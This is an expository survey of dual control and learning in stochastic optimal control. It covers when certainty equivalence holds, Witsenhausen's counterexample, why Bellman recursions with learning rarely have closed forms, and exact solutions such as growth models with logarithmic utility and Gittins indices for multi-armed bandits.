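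Derpich and Yüksel noticed that this is wrong when the estimate x̂ is zero. The certainty-equivalent action is then zero for every c, and E(B′) may also have its minimum at zero. Their three-period counterexample, in which the controller learns only the sign of the state, works this way.

Derpich and Yüksel's counterexample exposes a real error in the theorem, but it relies on a starting mean of exactly zero. If the mean were 1, with f, g and all the cost weights equal to 1, the certainty-equivalent first action would be −0.6, leaving a mean of 0.4. A slightly stronger action would bring the mean closer to zero and make the sign more informative at almost no extra cost, so certainty equivalence would fail.

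Derpich and Yüksel's replacement condition is more useful. The original theorem requires that no possible sequence of actions affects the error covariance, including actions that no sensible controller would take. Derpich and Yüksel require this only within some set of policies that contains both an optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. They also compare the average covariance across policies, instead of the covariance after each possible series of measurements. For linear dynamics and quadratic costs, this is enough to make certainty equivalence optimal.

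In one example, the sensor is perfect when the state lies between −M and M, and noisy outside that range. The starting state and the disturbances are bounded, and M is large enough that the usual linear controller always keeps the state inside the range. A very large action could push the state out and make the measurements noisy, so the problem has a dual effect under the 1974 definition. The usual controller is still optimal, because it achieves the same cost as it would with a perfect sensor everywhere, and no policy can do better.

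If certainty equivalence is optimal, the condition holds trivially for the set that contains only the certainty-equivalent policy. The condition therefore helps only when one can show that a set contains an optimal policy without already knowing that policy, as the comparison with a perfect sensor does here.

### When information does not change the expected future cost

In the model y = θu + e, every non-zero action reduces the variance of the belief about θ, so there is always a dual effect. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues asked when this effect would not change the expected cost-to-go. They considered a general cost-to-go function J(m, P), where m and P are the mean and variance of the belief.

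Let η = P − P′ be the reduction in variance that an action causes. The next belief has mean m + √η·w, with w standard normal, and variance P − η. For a small η,

E J(m + √η·w, P − η) ≈ J(m, P) + η(½ ∂²J/∂m² − ∂J/∂P)

Lower variance changes the future cost at the rate ∂J/∂P. But learning also makes the estimate move, and if J is curved in m, this movement changes the average cost as well. The two effects cancel when

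∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m²

Wang and colleagues prove that if J is smooth and does not grow too fast, the expected cost-to-go is the same for every action exactly when this equation holds at every belief. It is the heat equation, which describes how temperature spreads along a bar over time, but with P in place of time.

A simple example is J = m² + λP. Here ∂J/∂P is λ and half the second derivative with respect to m is 1, so the equation holds only when λ = 1. Calculating the expectation gives m² + λP + (1 − λ)η, so learning lowers the future cost if λ is above 1 and raises it if λ is below 1.

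To see how this affects the decision, suppose that the current loss is (u − θ)² and that the decision maker observes y but not the loss. The certainty-equivalent action is m. Leaving out terms that do not depend on u, the decision maker minimises

(u − m)² + (λ − 1)P/(1 + Pu²)

With m = 1 and P = 1, the best action is 1 if λ = 1, about 1.20 if λ = 2 and about 0.86 if λ = 0.5. Larger actions are more informative, so the decision maker chooses a larger action when J rewards information and a smaller one when J penalises it.

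Solving this problem backwards gives a J that does not satisfy the heat equation. In the last period the best action is m and the expected loss is P, so with two periods left J is P. Its derivative in P is 1 and its second derivative in m is 0. The decision maker minimises (u − m)² + P/(1 + Pu²), as in the case λ = 2, and should again choose 1.20 instead of 1, so certainty equivalence already fails one period before the end.

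Wang and colleagues show that the solutions of the heat equation are the functions of the form J(m, P) = E[φ(θ)], where φ(θ) is the cost-to-go when θ is known. If J is the true optimal cost-to-go, a decision maker who does not know θ expects the same cost as one who does. The equation can therefore hold at every belief only when knowing θ would not lower the expected cost. This makes it a poor way to find new separable problems, but a better way to check an approximate cost-to-go.

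An approximate cost-to-go J can make free information appear harmful. The true one cannot, because a Bayesian decision maker could always ignore the information and keep the old plan at the same expected cost. Suppose J = m² + 0.5P, with mean m = 0 and variance P = 1, so that the expected future cost is 0.5. If someone revealed θ for free, m would become θ and P would fall to zero, so the cost would be θ², which is 1 on average. Under this J, the free information doubles the expected cost. This can happen because an approximation is not necessarily the cost of the best available plan. A controller that relied on this J would avoid informative actions for no good reason.

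The argument assumes that the information is free, in the sense that it arrives without any change in the physical state. Esponda and Pouzo's negative values of experimentation come from problems in which beliefs and a physical state change together.

The same test works for the unknown-gain problem with a target r. With one period left, the lowest expected cost is 1 + r²P/(m² + P), and a little algebra gives

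∂J/∂P − ½ ∂²J/∂m² = r²(m² − P)²/(m² + P)³

This is never negative, as the argument about free information requires. At m = 0 it equals r²/P, so with two periods left a small action u lowers the expected future cost by about r²Pu², while raising the current cost by Pu². So if the target is more than one standard deviation of the noise (here 1) away from zero, the adaptive planner who stays at zero makes a mistake even with only two periods left.

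### When the controller forgets

The cases so far assume that the controller remembers its past measurements and actions. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a two-period problem showing that, without this memory, linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normal noise do not guarantee separation.

In the first period, the controller sees a state x₀, normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and moves it to x₁ = x₀ + u₁, incurring a loss of k²u₁². By the second period it has forgotten both x₀ and u₁. It sees only y = x₁ + e, where e is standard normal noise, and chooses u₂, incurring a loss of (x₁ − u₂)². The same problem can be described as two controllers, one for each period, who cannot communicate.

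Witsenhausen's problem is trivial if the controller remembers x₀. The controller does nothing in the first period and sets u₂ = x₀ in the second, for a total cost of zero. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) shows that, with memory, a linear rule is also optimal in versions with more periods and more general quadratic costs.

Without memory, the first action can carry a message to the second period. Witsenhausen's rule moves every positive x₀ to σ and every negative x₀ to −σ. If σ = 5, the controller later has to tell 5 from −5 through noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is easy. Nearly all the cost then comes from moving the state in the first period. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, compare the costs for σ = 5 and k = 0.2:

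| Rule for the first period | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.96 |
| Witsenhausen's two levels | 0.404 |
| Best rule from Lu and Li's numerical search | 0.174 |

Two very different linear rules both achieve the 0.96, one by keeping about 96% of x₀ and the other by keeping about 4%. Linear rules become harder to optimise with three periods, and Zhu and Başar found a case with three local minima.

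Dynamic programming in its usual form does not apply either, as *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) points out, because the controller in the second period does not have both observations. To interpret y, it needs the probability of each value of x₁. That probability depends on the action the first-period rule prescribes at every possible x₀, not just on the action taken. One therefore cannot solve the second period for each belief and then work backwards to choose a single first action.

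Witsenhausen proved that an optimal rule exists, but for decades nobody knew what it looked like. In October 2026 Lu and Li found exactly when it is linear. If σ is at most ½, a linear rule is optimal for every k. If σ is larger, a linear rule is optimal when k is at least

k_c = (2 − q)√(1 − q²)

where q is the number between 0 and 1 that solves σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1. This threshold is about 1.57 for σ = 1 and 1.98 for σ = 5, and approaches 2 as σ grows. When moving the state is expensive enough, then, elaborate signalling is not worth the cost. In this region the rule is x₁ = αx₀, and α is the only solution between 0 and 1 of k²(1 − α) = α/(1 + α²σ²)².

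Lu and Li prove that, below the threshold, the optimal rule is nonlinear and cannot be written in a large class of formulas. As x₀ grows, the ratio x₁/x₀ never settles to a single value, which rules out, for example, any formula made of finitely many polynomial or exponential pieces. The proof concerns only exact solutions, so a simple rule might still come very close to the lowest cost. The exact rule in this region remains unknown. In November 2026, Zhu and Başar wrote that the general problem still had no closed-form solution, even for two periods.

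Linear rules can be optimal even when the controller forgets. Başar describes a variant in which the first-period cost is k²x₁² and the controller estimates x₀ instead of x₁ in the second period. A linear rule is optimal for this variant. The difference is that Witsenhausen's final cost, (x₁ − u₂)², contains a product of the two decisions and the variant's cost does not. The variant is still not certainty equivalent. Without noise, an arbitrarily small x₁ would be enough to reveal x₀, but with noise the controller may have to choose a larger x₁, at a higher first-period cost, to make the signal stronger.

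## Why is there usually no closed-form solution?

When separation fails, the decision maker has to solve the full Bellman equation, with the belief as part of the state. A closed-form solution is a formula for the value function built from finitely many standard functions. To find one by working backwards, the decision maker has to apply three operations to the formula in every period: replace the current belief with the one that Bayes' rule gives after the next observation, average over the possible observations, and optimise over the action. The formula keeps its form only if it belongs to a class of functions that all three operations preserve. Quadratics are such a class in the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, where each step only changes their coefficients. With learning, the operations preserve hardly any class, even in the unknown-gain problem.

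### The last period

In the unknown-gain problem, the output is y = θu + e, the target is r, and the belief about θ is normal with mean m and variance P. Completing the square in the expected one-period cost gives

(mu − r)² + Pu² + 1 = (m² + P)(u − rm/(m² + P))² + r²P/(m² + P) + 1

The squared term is zero at the action found earlier, u = rm/(m² + P), so the cost-to-go with one period left is

V_1(m, P) = 1 + r²P/(m² + P)

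Control theorists call this action cautious because the variance in the denominator makes it smaller than r/m. As a function of m, the cost is a bell-shaped curve called a Lorentzian. It peaks at 1 + r² when m = 0, and the part above 1 falls to half its maximum at m = ±√P.

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, find the same kind of rule for a system with a physical state, x′ = ax + bu + noise, where the controller does not know b and each action u adds Uu² to the loss. If b has mean μ and variance σ², the best last action is −aμx/(U + μ² + σ²). By the principle of optimality, this holds however long the problem has been running. Ritschel (2023), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, applies the argument to systems whose output depends on several earlier outputs and actions. The cautious rule again gives the last action, but the earlier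 steps have no analytical solution.

V_1 is a simple formula, but it is not quadratic in the belief. To see which operation is responsible, suppose the decision maker had to fix two actions, u₁ and u₂, in advance. The expected total cost would be

(m² + P)(u₁² + u₂²) − 2rm(u₁ + u₂) + 2r² + 2

Updating by Bayes' rule and then averaging leaves this quadratic expression unchanged, because the expected updated values of m and m² + P equal their current values. The fraction appears only when the decision maker can choose u₂ after seeing the first output, because minimising a quadratic in u involves dividing by the coefficient of u². In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem that coefficient is a known number, but here it is m² + P, which depends on what the decision maker has observed.

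*Analysis of approximations of dual control* (Lindoff, Holst and Wittenmark, 1999) similarly attributes the difficulty to the need to alternate between minimising and averaging. Each minimisation produces a more complicated function, which the planner must then average before minimising again.

### One period earlier

With two periods left, the planner has to average V_1 over the next belief. An action u reduces the variance from P to P′ = P/(1 + Pu²), and the next mean m′ is normal with mean m and variance P − P′. The planner therefore needs

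E[P′/(m′² + P′)]

This is a Lorentzian curve averaged over a normal distribution. Up to a scale factor, it is a Voigt function, which can't be written as a combination of powers, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions.

The formula is shortest when m = 0. Let s = |u|√P, which measures how informative the action is relative to the noise. The fraction then reduces to 1/(1 + s²w²), where w is a standard normal variable, and its average is

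A(s) = √(π/2) · (1/s) · exp(1/(2s²)) · Pr(|w| > 1/s)

For s = 1, the probability is 0.317 and A is 0.656. If P = 1, an action of 1 therefore removes about a third of the cost that ignorance of θ would otherwise add next period. Including the current cost, the decision maker minimises

2 + r² + s² + r²A(s)

If r is greater than 1, setting the derivative to zero gives the equation for the best s:

2s⁴ = r²[(1 + s²)A(s) − 1]

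The unknown s appears in powers, in an exponential and in a normal probability, and there is no known elementary formula for it. We can easily calculate the target r for which a given s is best (s = 1 is best when r is about 2.53), but this gives a table rather than a rule for choosing u. When m is not zero, the equation also contains m and P separately.

The lack of an elementary formula would not matter much by itself, because a computer can evaluate a normal probability as easily as a sine, and the two-period problem only requires a search over one number. But Voigt functions do not carry over to the next step back, because V_2, the cost-to-go with two periods left, comes from a minimisation with no explicit solution. With three periods left, the planner has to average V_2 over the next mean and variance without an expression to put inside the integral.

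Minimisation also makes V_2 less smooth. If r is greater than 1 and m = 0, there are two best actions, u and −u, because the decision maker has to try something but has no reason to prefer either sign. When m moves slightly away from 0, the action with the same sign as m becomes better. V_2 falls on both sides of m = 0 with a slope of size 2r|u|, so it has a sharp peak there. V_1 and its average are smooth, so the peak comes entirely from switching between two equally good actions.

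Klenske and Hennig find the same difficulty in their system. After the first action, the best second action is a ratio of polynomials in the unknown b. The cost includes the square of this ratio, and they report that the resulting expectations have no closed form, citing work by Aoki from 1967. They also write that the degree of the polynomials grows with the planning horizon. This applies to a controller that uses a fixed rule of this kind, such as the cautious rule, in every period. The optimal rule is more complicated, because it is not a ratio of polynomials when two or more decisions remain.

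Wang and colleagues use the same observation model with different current costs, and also note that the backward recursion generally has no closed form. They add that most solutions in the literature are approximate, numerical or asymptotic. For example, *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (1986) computes the control law for a system that accumulates its inputs, and reviews the numerical problems of solving the Bellman equation.

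Letting the parameter change over time does not generally help. Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, observes that constant unknown parameters are as difficult as randomly drifting ones. Suppose that each period the gain becomes dθ plus a normal shock with variance q. The belief stays normal, and the variance update becomes

P′ = d²P/(1 + Pu²) + q

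The planner still has to average a fraction and minimise the result, except when d = 0. In that case, each period brings a completely new gain and there is nothing to learn.

### When the belief has no fixed form

The unknown-gain problem is a favourable case because two numbers always describe the belief. The outputs are not jointly normal, because each action can depend nonlinearly on earlier outputs. Åström credits David Mayne with noticing in 1963 that the belief about the parameters is still exactly normal in systems of this type. The controller knows the action when it sees the output, so each update is the standard one for a normal distribution.

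In other problems, the belief itself creates the two further obstacles that Koulovatianos and colleagues name. When the belief state is infinite-dimensional, a formula for the value function has to give a number for every possible density of θ. Such a formula may still exist if the value depends on the density only through a few averages, as it does in their solved growth model, but the Bellman equation does not guarantee this.

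The other obstacle is that Bayes' rule can change the type of distribution. In their monopoly paper, Koulovatianos and colleagues note that a normal prior leads to a non-normal posterior for most distributions of the data. For example, suppose the sensor in the unknown-gain problem gives a faulty reading one time in ten, with noise variance 100 instead of 1, and the decision maker cannot tell which readings are faulty. After one observation, the posterior is a weighted mixture of two normal distributions, one for a good reading and one for a faulty reading. Even with this slightly more realistic sensor, the belief no longer has a description of fixed length, because each further observation doubles the number of components. After 20 observations there are more than a million.

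Linear dynamics and normal noise do not guarantee a closed-form solution. If the controller observes the state x only with noise and also does not know the coefficient f in x′ = fx + gu + v, it must update its belief about the product fx, in which both factors are unknown. The product of two normal variables is not normal in general, so the exact belief does not stay normal. Klenske and Hennig therefore approximate the belief before they approximate the control problem.

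The conjugate families that Koulovatianos and colleagues recommend exist whenever the data have a sufficient statistic whose size stays fixed as observations accumulate. Exponential families, which include the normal, Poisson and binomial distributions, have such a statistic. In the 1930s Georges Darmois, Bernard Koopman and Edwin Pitman showed that, under smoothness conditions, only exponential families have one if the range of possible observations does not depend on the parameter.

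### What conjugacy does not cure

A conjugate prior keeps the belief in the same family after each update, but does not determine how the value function depends on that belief. In the unknown-gain problem, for example, the normal prior is conjugate, yet the planner must still take the expectation of a fraction.

Allowing only finitely many values of θ has the same limitation. Suppose that θ is either 1 or 3, and let b be the probability of 3. The belief is then a single number. But the mean of θ is 1 + 2b and the mean of θ² is 1 + 8b, so the lowest expected cost in the last period is

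1 + 4r²b(1 − b)/(1 + 8b)

With normal noise of variance 1, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on 3 by exp(2uy − 4u²). One period earlier, the planner has to substitute the updated b into this fraction and average over y. Even with such a simple belief, this gives another integral with no known elementary formula.

Value functions do keep a recognisable form if the possible parameters, observations and actions are all finite in number. In the earlier choice between a safe and a risky option, the last-period payoff is the larger of 0.5 and 0.3 + 0.5b, where b is the probability that the risky option is the good one. Trying it succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.5b, and success raises the belief to 0.8b/(0.3 + 0.5b). Multiplying the payoff after success by the probability of success gives the larger of

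0.15 + 0.25b and 0.09 + 0.55b

Both are straight lines in b. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of success, but averaging multiplies by the same probability, so the denominator cancels. The same happens with the payoff after a failure, and choosing the best option again gives a maximum of straight lines. When applied to functions made of finitely many straight pieces, all three operations therefore produce functions of the same kind, but the number of pieces can grow every period, so the formula can keep getting longer.

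This cancellation does not give the unknown-gain problem a closed-form solution. When θ is either 1 or 3, the expected cost of any fixed action is a straight line in b. But the decision maker chooses from a continuous range of actions, and the minimum of infinitely many straight lines can be a curve. The outputs are also continuous, so averaging over them requires an integral instead of a finite sum.

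### Infinite horizons and guess-and-verify

If the problem has no last period, there is no simple V_1 to start from. The value function appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, as V(s, b) today and V(s′, b′) tomorrow, and the equation must hold for every state and belief at once. One could still solve problems with longer and longer horizons and take the limit, but the value function usually stops having a closed form after the first step or two.

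The main remaining way to find a formula is to guess one with unknown coefficients, substitute it into both sides of the Bellman equation, and check whether some coefficients make the two sides equal. Economists call this guess-and-verify. It avoids the backward recursion but still requires closure, meaning that the three operations must return a function of the same form as the guess. The guess must also describe tomorrow's value at every belief the data could produce.

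Sometimes a guess removes the physical state from the problem but leaves the belief. Koulovatianos and colleagues give an example in a variant of their growth model. Output is capital multiplied by a shock η, and utility is c^(1−1/γ)/(1 − 1/γ), with γ positive and not equal to 1. The planner consumes a fraction of output that depends only on the belief. That fraction is κ(b)^(−γ), where κ has to satisfy

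κ(b) = { 1 + δ^γ (E_b[η^(1−1/γ) κ(b′)])^γ }^(1/γ)

Output has dropped out of the equation, so κ depends only on the belief. But κ appears on both sides, at today's belief and at all of tomorrow's possible beliefs, and the powers γ and 1/γ make the equation nonlinear. Koulovatianos and colleagues leave this case to numerical research. In their solved model with logarithmic utility, the corresponding equation is linear in κ, so it can be solved explicitly.

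The verification step is easy to get wrong. In the monopoly model with costs, Koulovatianos and colleagues guess that the value of capital k is Z(b)k^ρ plus a term that does not depend on k, where ρ is a known constant. The Bellman step preserves this form, but when they solve for Z, they treat the average of Z(b′) over tomorrow's beliefs as if it were equal to Z(b).

That step is correct when the firm has no costs, because Z is then proportional to the expected demand shock, which has no predictable drift. With costs, the firm changes its supply as the expected shock changes. Z is then a convex function of the expected shock, so its average over tomorrow's beliefs is higher than its value today. Koulovatianos and colleagues' formula is therefore the adaptive planner's rule. The learning planner's Z must still satisfy an unsolved equation linking today's belief to tomorrow's.

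## Which non-separable problems have been solved exactly?

Guess-and-verify works in one growth model with learning, and a few other non-separable problems also have exact solutions. Some have a formula for the optimal policy, while others break into pieces small enough to solve by computer. Each solution depends on a special feature of the problem that small changes usually remove.

### Growth with logarithmic utility

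Koulovatianos and colleagues added learning to a growth model that Leonard Mirman and Itzhak Zilcha published in 1975, and solved the resulting model exactly. In the version with learning, consuming c out of output y gives utility ln c, and capital k produces k^η next period, where the shock η lies between 0 and 1.

Since ln(k^η) = η ln k, a natural guess for the value function is κ₁(b) ln y + κ₂(b), where b is the belief about θ. Substituting it into the Bellman equation gives

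κ₁(b) ln y + κ₂(b) = max over c of { ln c + δE_b[ηκ₁(b′)] ln(y − c) + δE_b[κ₂(b′)] }

The best c is y/(1 + δE_b[ηκ₁(b′)]). Putting it back and comparing the coefficients of ln y on the two sides gives

κ₁(b) = 1 + δE_b[ηκ₁(b′)]

so the planner consumes y/κ₁(b). This equation still links today's belief to all of tomorrow's possible beliefs, but it is linear in κ₁. Let μ(θ) be the mean shock for a given θ. If the planner knew θ, the solution would be 1/(1 − δμ(θ)). When θ is unknown, the solution is the average of these values:

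κ₁(b) = Σ b(θ)/(1 − δμ(θ))

To check this, write φ(η | θ) for the probability of a shock given θ, and φ_b(η) for its overall probability under the belief b. Bayes' rule gives b′(θ) = b(θ)φ(η | θ)/φ_b(η). Averaging over the shocks multiplies by φ_b(η), which cancels the denominator:

E_b[ηκ₁(b′)] = Σ b(θ)μ(θ)/(1 − δμ(θ))

Multiplying by δ and adding 1 gives back κ₁(b). The same cancellation kept the value function piecewise linear in the earlier two-option example. Here it works for any prior, conjugate or not, and any shock distribution on the unit interval, because κ₁ is linear in the belief however many values θ can take. In one of Koulovatianos and colleagues' examples, the planner does not know whether the shock has a beta or a truncated normal distribution.

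Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the mean shock is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. An informed planner would consume 82% of output in the first case and 28% in the second. The adaptive planner uses the average mean, 0.5, and consumes 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. For the learning planner,

κ₁ = 0.5/0.82 + 0.5/0.28 = 2.395

and the share consumed is 1/2.395, or about 41.7%. The adaptive planner's share is the arithmetic mean of the two informed shares, and the learning planner's is their harmonic mean. A harmonic mean is never larger than an arithmetic one, so in this model anticipating learning always lowers consumption, as Koulovatianos and colleagues prove.

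An extra 1% of output today raises the next output by η%, the one after by η% times the next shock, and so on. These two shocks come from the same unknown distribution, so the learning planner expects their product to be the average of μ², which is 0.34. The adaptive planner in effect uses 0.5², or 0.25, so it undervalues investment.

The speed of learning does not affect today's choice. If the shock always equals its mean, one observation reveals θ, and the planner consumes 82% or 28% next period. If the shock is instead 1 with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and otherwise 0, one observation leaves the planner unsure, and the next share is about 32% after a 1 and 59% after a 0. The first share is 41.7% in both cases. Even a planner who could never observe the shocks would choose 41.7%, as long as they took into account that all the shocks have the same unknown mean. The gap between the adaptive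 and learning planners therefore comes from this shared mean.

The value of better information is all in κ₂, which satisfies

κ₂(b) = (κ₁ − 1) ln(κ₁ − 1) − κ₁ ln κ₁ + δE_b[κ₂(b′)]

with κ₁ evaluated at b. The first two terms are together convex in κ₁, so more informative shocks raise the planner's expected payoff. In general κ₂ is an infinite sum with no simple formula. The planner can ignore it because learning is passive. If investment changed how informative the shocks were, κ₂ would enter the choice of c and the solution would fail.

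Not knowing θ can also raise consumption. Suppose η has a beta distribution with parameters α and 2, where α is 1 or 3 with equal probability. An informed planner with α = 2, the average, consumes 55.0% of output. The learning planner consumes 55.5% and the adaptive planner 58%. The mean shock α/(α + 2) is concave in α, so uncertainty about α lowers the expected shock. Koulovatianos and colleagues show that the resulting rise in consumption can outweigh the reduction from anticipating learning, as it does here.

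### Other growth models

If production is linear, with output ηk, and utility is still logarithmic, the planner consumes the fraction 1 − δ whatever it believes, so the problem is separable. If utility is instead c^(1−1/γ)/(1 − 1/γ), the nonlinear equation for κ given earlier determines the consumed share.

Mirman, Reffett and Santugini (2013), in *On Learning and Growth*, studied this case and characterised its unique optimal policy for any horizon, without conjugate priors. They argue that the logarithmic model hides important effects of learning. One such effect appears with γ = ½. With one decision left,

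κ(b) = (1 + √(δE_b[1/η]))²

which contains a square root of the expectation. It is not linear in the belief, so one period earlier Bayes' denominator no longer cancels, and the planner's choice depends on how informative the shock is. The recursion can continue for any number of periods, but each step adds another average inside a power. A characterisation of this kind identifies the policy without giving a short formula for it.

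The journal version, *On learning and growth* (2015), extends the characterisation of optimal growth under learning to general utility and production functions. It also solves an infinite-horizon problem with experimentation, which the logarithmic model excludes. In *Learning and Technological Progress in Dynamic Games* (2014), Mirman and Santugini found the unique symmetric equilibrium of a game in which players extract a shared resource, invest in technology to improve it, and learn how well that investment works. They solved it without assuming that the players are adaptive learners, although they describe such games as generally intractable.

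### Bandits with independent arms

The best-known non-separable problem with an exact solution is the multi-armed bandit, which involves active learning. Each period, the decision maker chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a payoff that carries information about that arm only. The other arms, and the beliefs about them, do not change. The aim is to maximise the expected discounted sum of payoffs over an infinite horizon.

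John Gittins and David Jones presented the solution to the multi-armed bandit problem at a meeting in Budapest in 1972. In *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, Weber repeats a story from the statistician Peter Whittle about how surprising it was. An eminent researcher, asked how they would react to hearing that the problem had been solved, replied that it "is not of such a nature that it can be solved".

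Their solution gives each arm a number, now called its Gittins index, and always pulls the arm with the highest index. To find an arm's index, imagine that the only alternative is a safe arm that pays a known amount λ every period. The index is the λ at which the decision maker would be equally happy to start with either arm, knowing that they can abandon the uncertain one at any time. Equivalently, it is

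G = max over τ of E[discounted payoffs before τ] / E[discounted time before τ]

where τ is a rule for when to stop, based only on what the decision maker has seen so far.

Suppose an arm pays either 1 every period or 0 every period, with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best rule is to pull once, continue forever if the arm pays 1, and stop if it pays 0. A payment of 1 forever is worth 10 today, so the expected discounted payoff is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The expected discounted time is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. The index is therefore 5/5.5, or 0.909, so the decision maker should try this arm even if a safe arm pays 0.9. An adaptive planner would choose the safe arm because the uncertain arm's expected payoff is only 0.5.

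Most indices have to be computed numerically. In an example from Weber, a doctor gives one of several drugs to each patient, and each drug has an unknown success rate with a uniform prior. The indices below are for a discount factor of 0.9.

| Successes | Failures | Expected success rate | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.703 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
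| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.635 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.429 | 0.518 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.467 | 0.514 |

The untried drug has an index of 0.703, compared with 0.909 for the arm that reveals its type at once. Both have an expected payoff of 0.5, but the drug's index is lower because the doctor needs many patients to learn about it. The last two rows show why the doctor should not choose by expected success rate alone. The drug with two successes in five trials has a slightly lower expected success rate than the one with six in thirteen, but the doctor should use the less-tested drug next because there is more left to learn about it.

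The index separates the arms from one another but does not separate control from learning, because each arm's index solves a dynamic program that allows for future learning about that arm. With five drugs and 1,000 possible beliefs about each, the joint problem has 10¹⁵ belief states, while the index method requires solving five separate problems with 1,000 states each. The theorem also applies when nothing is unknown. Weber uses it to find the best order for jobs on a single machine, since working on one job leaves the others unchanged.

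### Why the index is optimal

In Weber's proof, a gambler keeps the payoffs but pays a charge for each pull. An arm's fair charge, which equals its index, is the highest constant charge at which the gambler would start pulling it, with the right to stop at any time. For the arm that pays 1 or 0 forever, the fair charge is 0.909. The first pull loses 0.409 on average. With probability one half the arm is good, and the gambler then profits by 0.091 in every later period. The discounted expected value of that profit is also 0.409, so the gambler breaks even.

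Now suppose that whenever an arm's index falls below its current charge, the charge drops to the new index. If the index rises, the charge stays where it is. The argument then has three steps:

1. The gambler cannot make a positive expected profit by any strategy, because no arm offers one. The expected payoffs from any strategy are therefore at most the expected charges paid.
2. The charges on each arm never rise, and they depend only on that arm's own results. To make the discounted total of charges as large as possible, the gambler should pay the largest ones first, by always pulling the arm with the highest current charge. If one arm's charges would be 10, 10, 9, 5 and another's 20, 15, 7, 4, the best order is 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 4.
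3. With this strategy the gambler breaks even, because they never leave an arm while its index is above its charge. The payoffs therefore equal the charges on average.

The index strategy therefore collects the largest total that step 1 allows. The charges were used only in the proof, so the strategy is also optimal without them. Weber (1992) published this argument in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* and used it to show that an extra arm adds less value when more arms are already available.

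### Pandora's box

For some problems the index has a simple formula. In a search problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979, Pandora has several closed boxes with independent random prizes. Opening a box costs c and reveals its prize v. She can stop whenever she likes and take the best prize she has found. The index G of a closed box solves

E[max(v − G, 0)] = c

The index of a closed box is the value of a prize in hand at which the expected gain from opening the box equals the cost of opening it. The index of an open box is its prize.

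Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, work through a case in which Pandora already has a prize of 10 and two boxes remain, each costing 1 to open. The first contains 14 with probability ½, the second contains 18 with probability ⅕, and each is otherwise empty. If she could open only one more box, the first would be better, with an expected gain of 1 compared with 0.6. But the second has the higher index, 13 compared with 12, so she should open it first. Opening the second box, and then the first only if the second is empty, has an expected value of 11.4, compared with 11.3 for the reverse order.

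The optimal policy opens the box with the rarer, larger prize first, because finding that prize saves the cost of opening the other box, and if the box is empty, the other can still be opened. A rule that looks only one step ahead does not account for this. The loss here is small, but Scully and Terenin note that it can be arbitrarily large in other examples.

### What breaks the index

Scully and Terenin describe the optimality theorem as rather fragile. The proof requires that pulling one arm does not change the others and that there is only one way to use each arm.

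**Correlated arms.** Suppose one of two arms yields 1 every period and the other loses 20, and the decision maker does not know which is which. A third arm yields nothing but reveals which of the two is good. A fourth always yields 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, each of the first two arms has a negative index when considered alone, and the third has an index of 0. The index rule therefore chooses the fourth arm forever, for a discounted total of 1. Pulling the third arm once and then the good arm forever yields a discounted total of 9.

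Boxes are usually correlated in Bayesian optimisation, which seeks the highest point of an unknown function with as few evaluations as possible. Each point acts as a box, and its value provides information about nearby points. An index can still be computed at each point from the current beliefs. As Scully and Terenin explain, that index accounts for what past evaluations revealed about other points, but not for what the next one will reveal about them. The proof that the index is optimal no longer applies.

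Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram proved in 1994 that, with switching costs, no index of any kind gives an optimal strategy in general. Suppose one arm pays 10 the first time and nothing afterwards, another pays 9 every time, and the discount factor is 0.9. The arms' indices are 10 and 9. If switching is free, taking the 10 first and then switching is worth 91, compared with 90 for always choosing the second arm. If each switch costs 2, the first plan is worth only 89.2. The cost of leaving an arm matters only if another arm is better, so it can't be assigned to either arm alone.

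An index that treats unused arms as frozen can fail when arms change while idle. Suppose a payoff of 10 is available only today and a payoff of 11 can be taken once, at any time. The index picks the 11 first and loses the 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the 10 first and then the 11 is worth 10 + 0.9 × 11 = 19.9. The index also fails when there is a fixed final period, because the time left runs down for every arm at once. It fails too when an unknown success rate drifts over time, because the decision maker becomes less certain about the arms they are not using.

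Whittle called problems of this type restless bandits. In 1999 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding an optimal strategy for them is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient general algorithm exists unless some widely believed conjectures about computation are false.

Some problems allow more than one way to use an arm. For example, suppose Pandora may take a box without opening it. Taking the box that contains 14 or nothing unopened is worth 7 on average. If she also has another prize, worth α, opening the box first is worth 6 + α/2 on average. She should take the box unopened if α is below 2, open it if α is between 2 and 12, and take the other prize if α is above 12. The best way to use the box depends on what else she has, so one number cannot summarise the box.

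Scully and Terenin report, citing Fu and colleagues, that this small change makes the problem NP-hard. Whittle identified an exception, which applies when each arm has one action that is the best way to use it whatever the alternative. For Pandora's boxes, that condition holds only when opening costs are so high that Pandora would never want to open any box.

### Investing with an unknown mean return

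Working in continuous time can turn a Bellman equation with hard-to-compute averages into a differential equation with a known solution. A standard example is an investor who divides wealth between a safe asset and a stock whose mean return is unknown. The investor is too small to move the stock's price and sees it whether or not they own the stock, so learning is passive. But the problem is not separable in general, because a rise in the price changes both the investor's wealth and the estimate of future returns.

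Let θ be the stock's mean return above the safe rate, with belief N(m, P), and let σ² be the annual variance of its returns. The investor can trade continuously without cost, borrow and sell short, and wants to maximise the expected value of W^(1−R)/(1 − R), where W is final wealth and R measures risk aversion. The belief's variance P falls at the rate P²/σ², whatever the investor or the price does.

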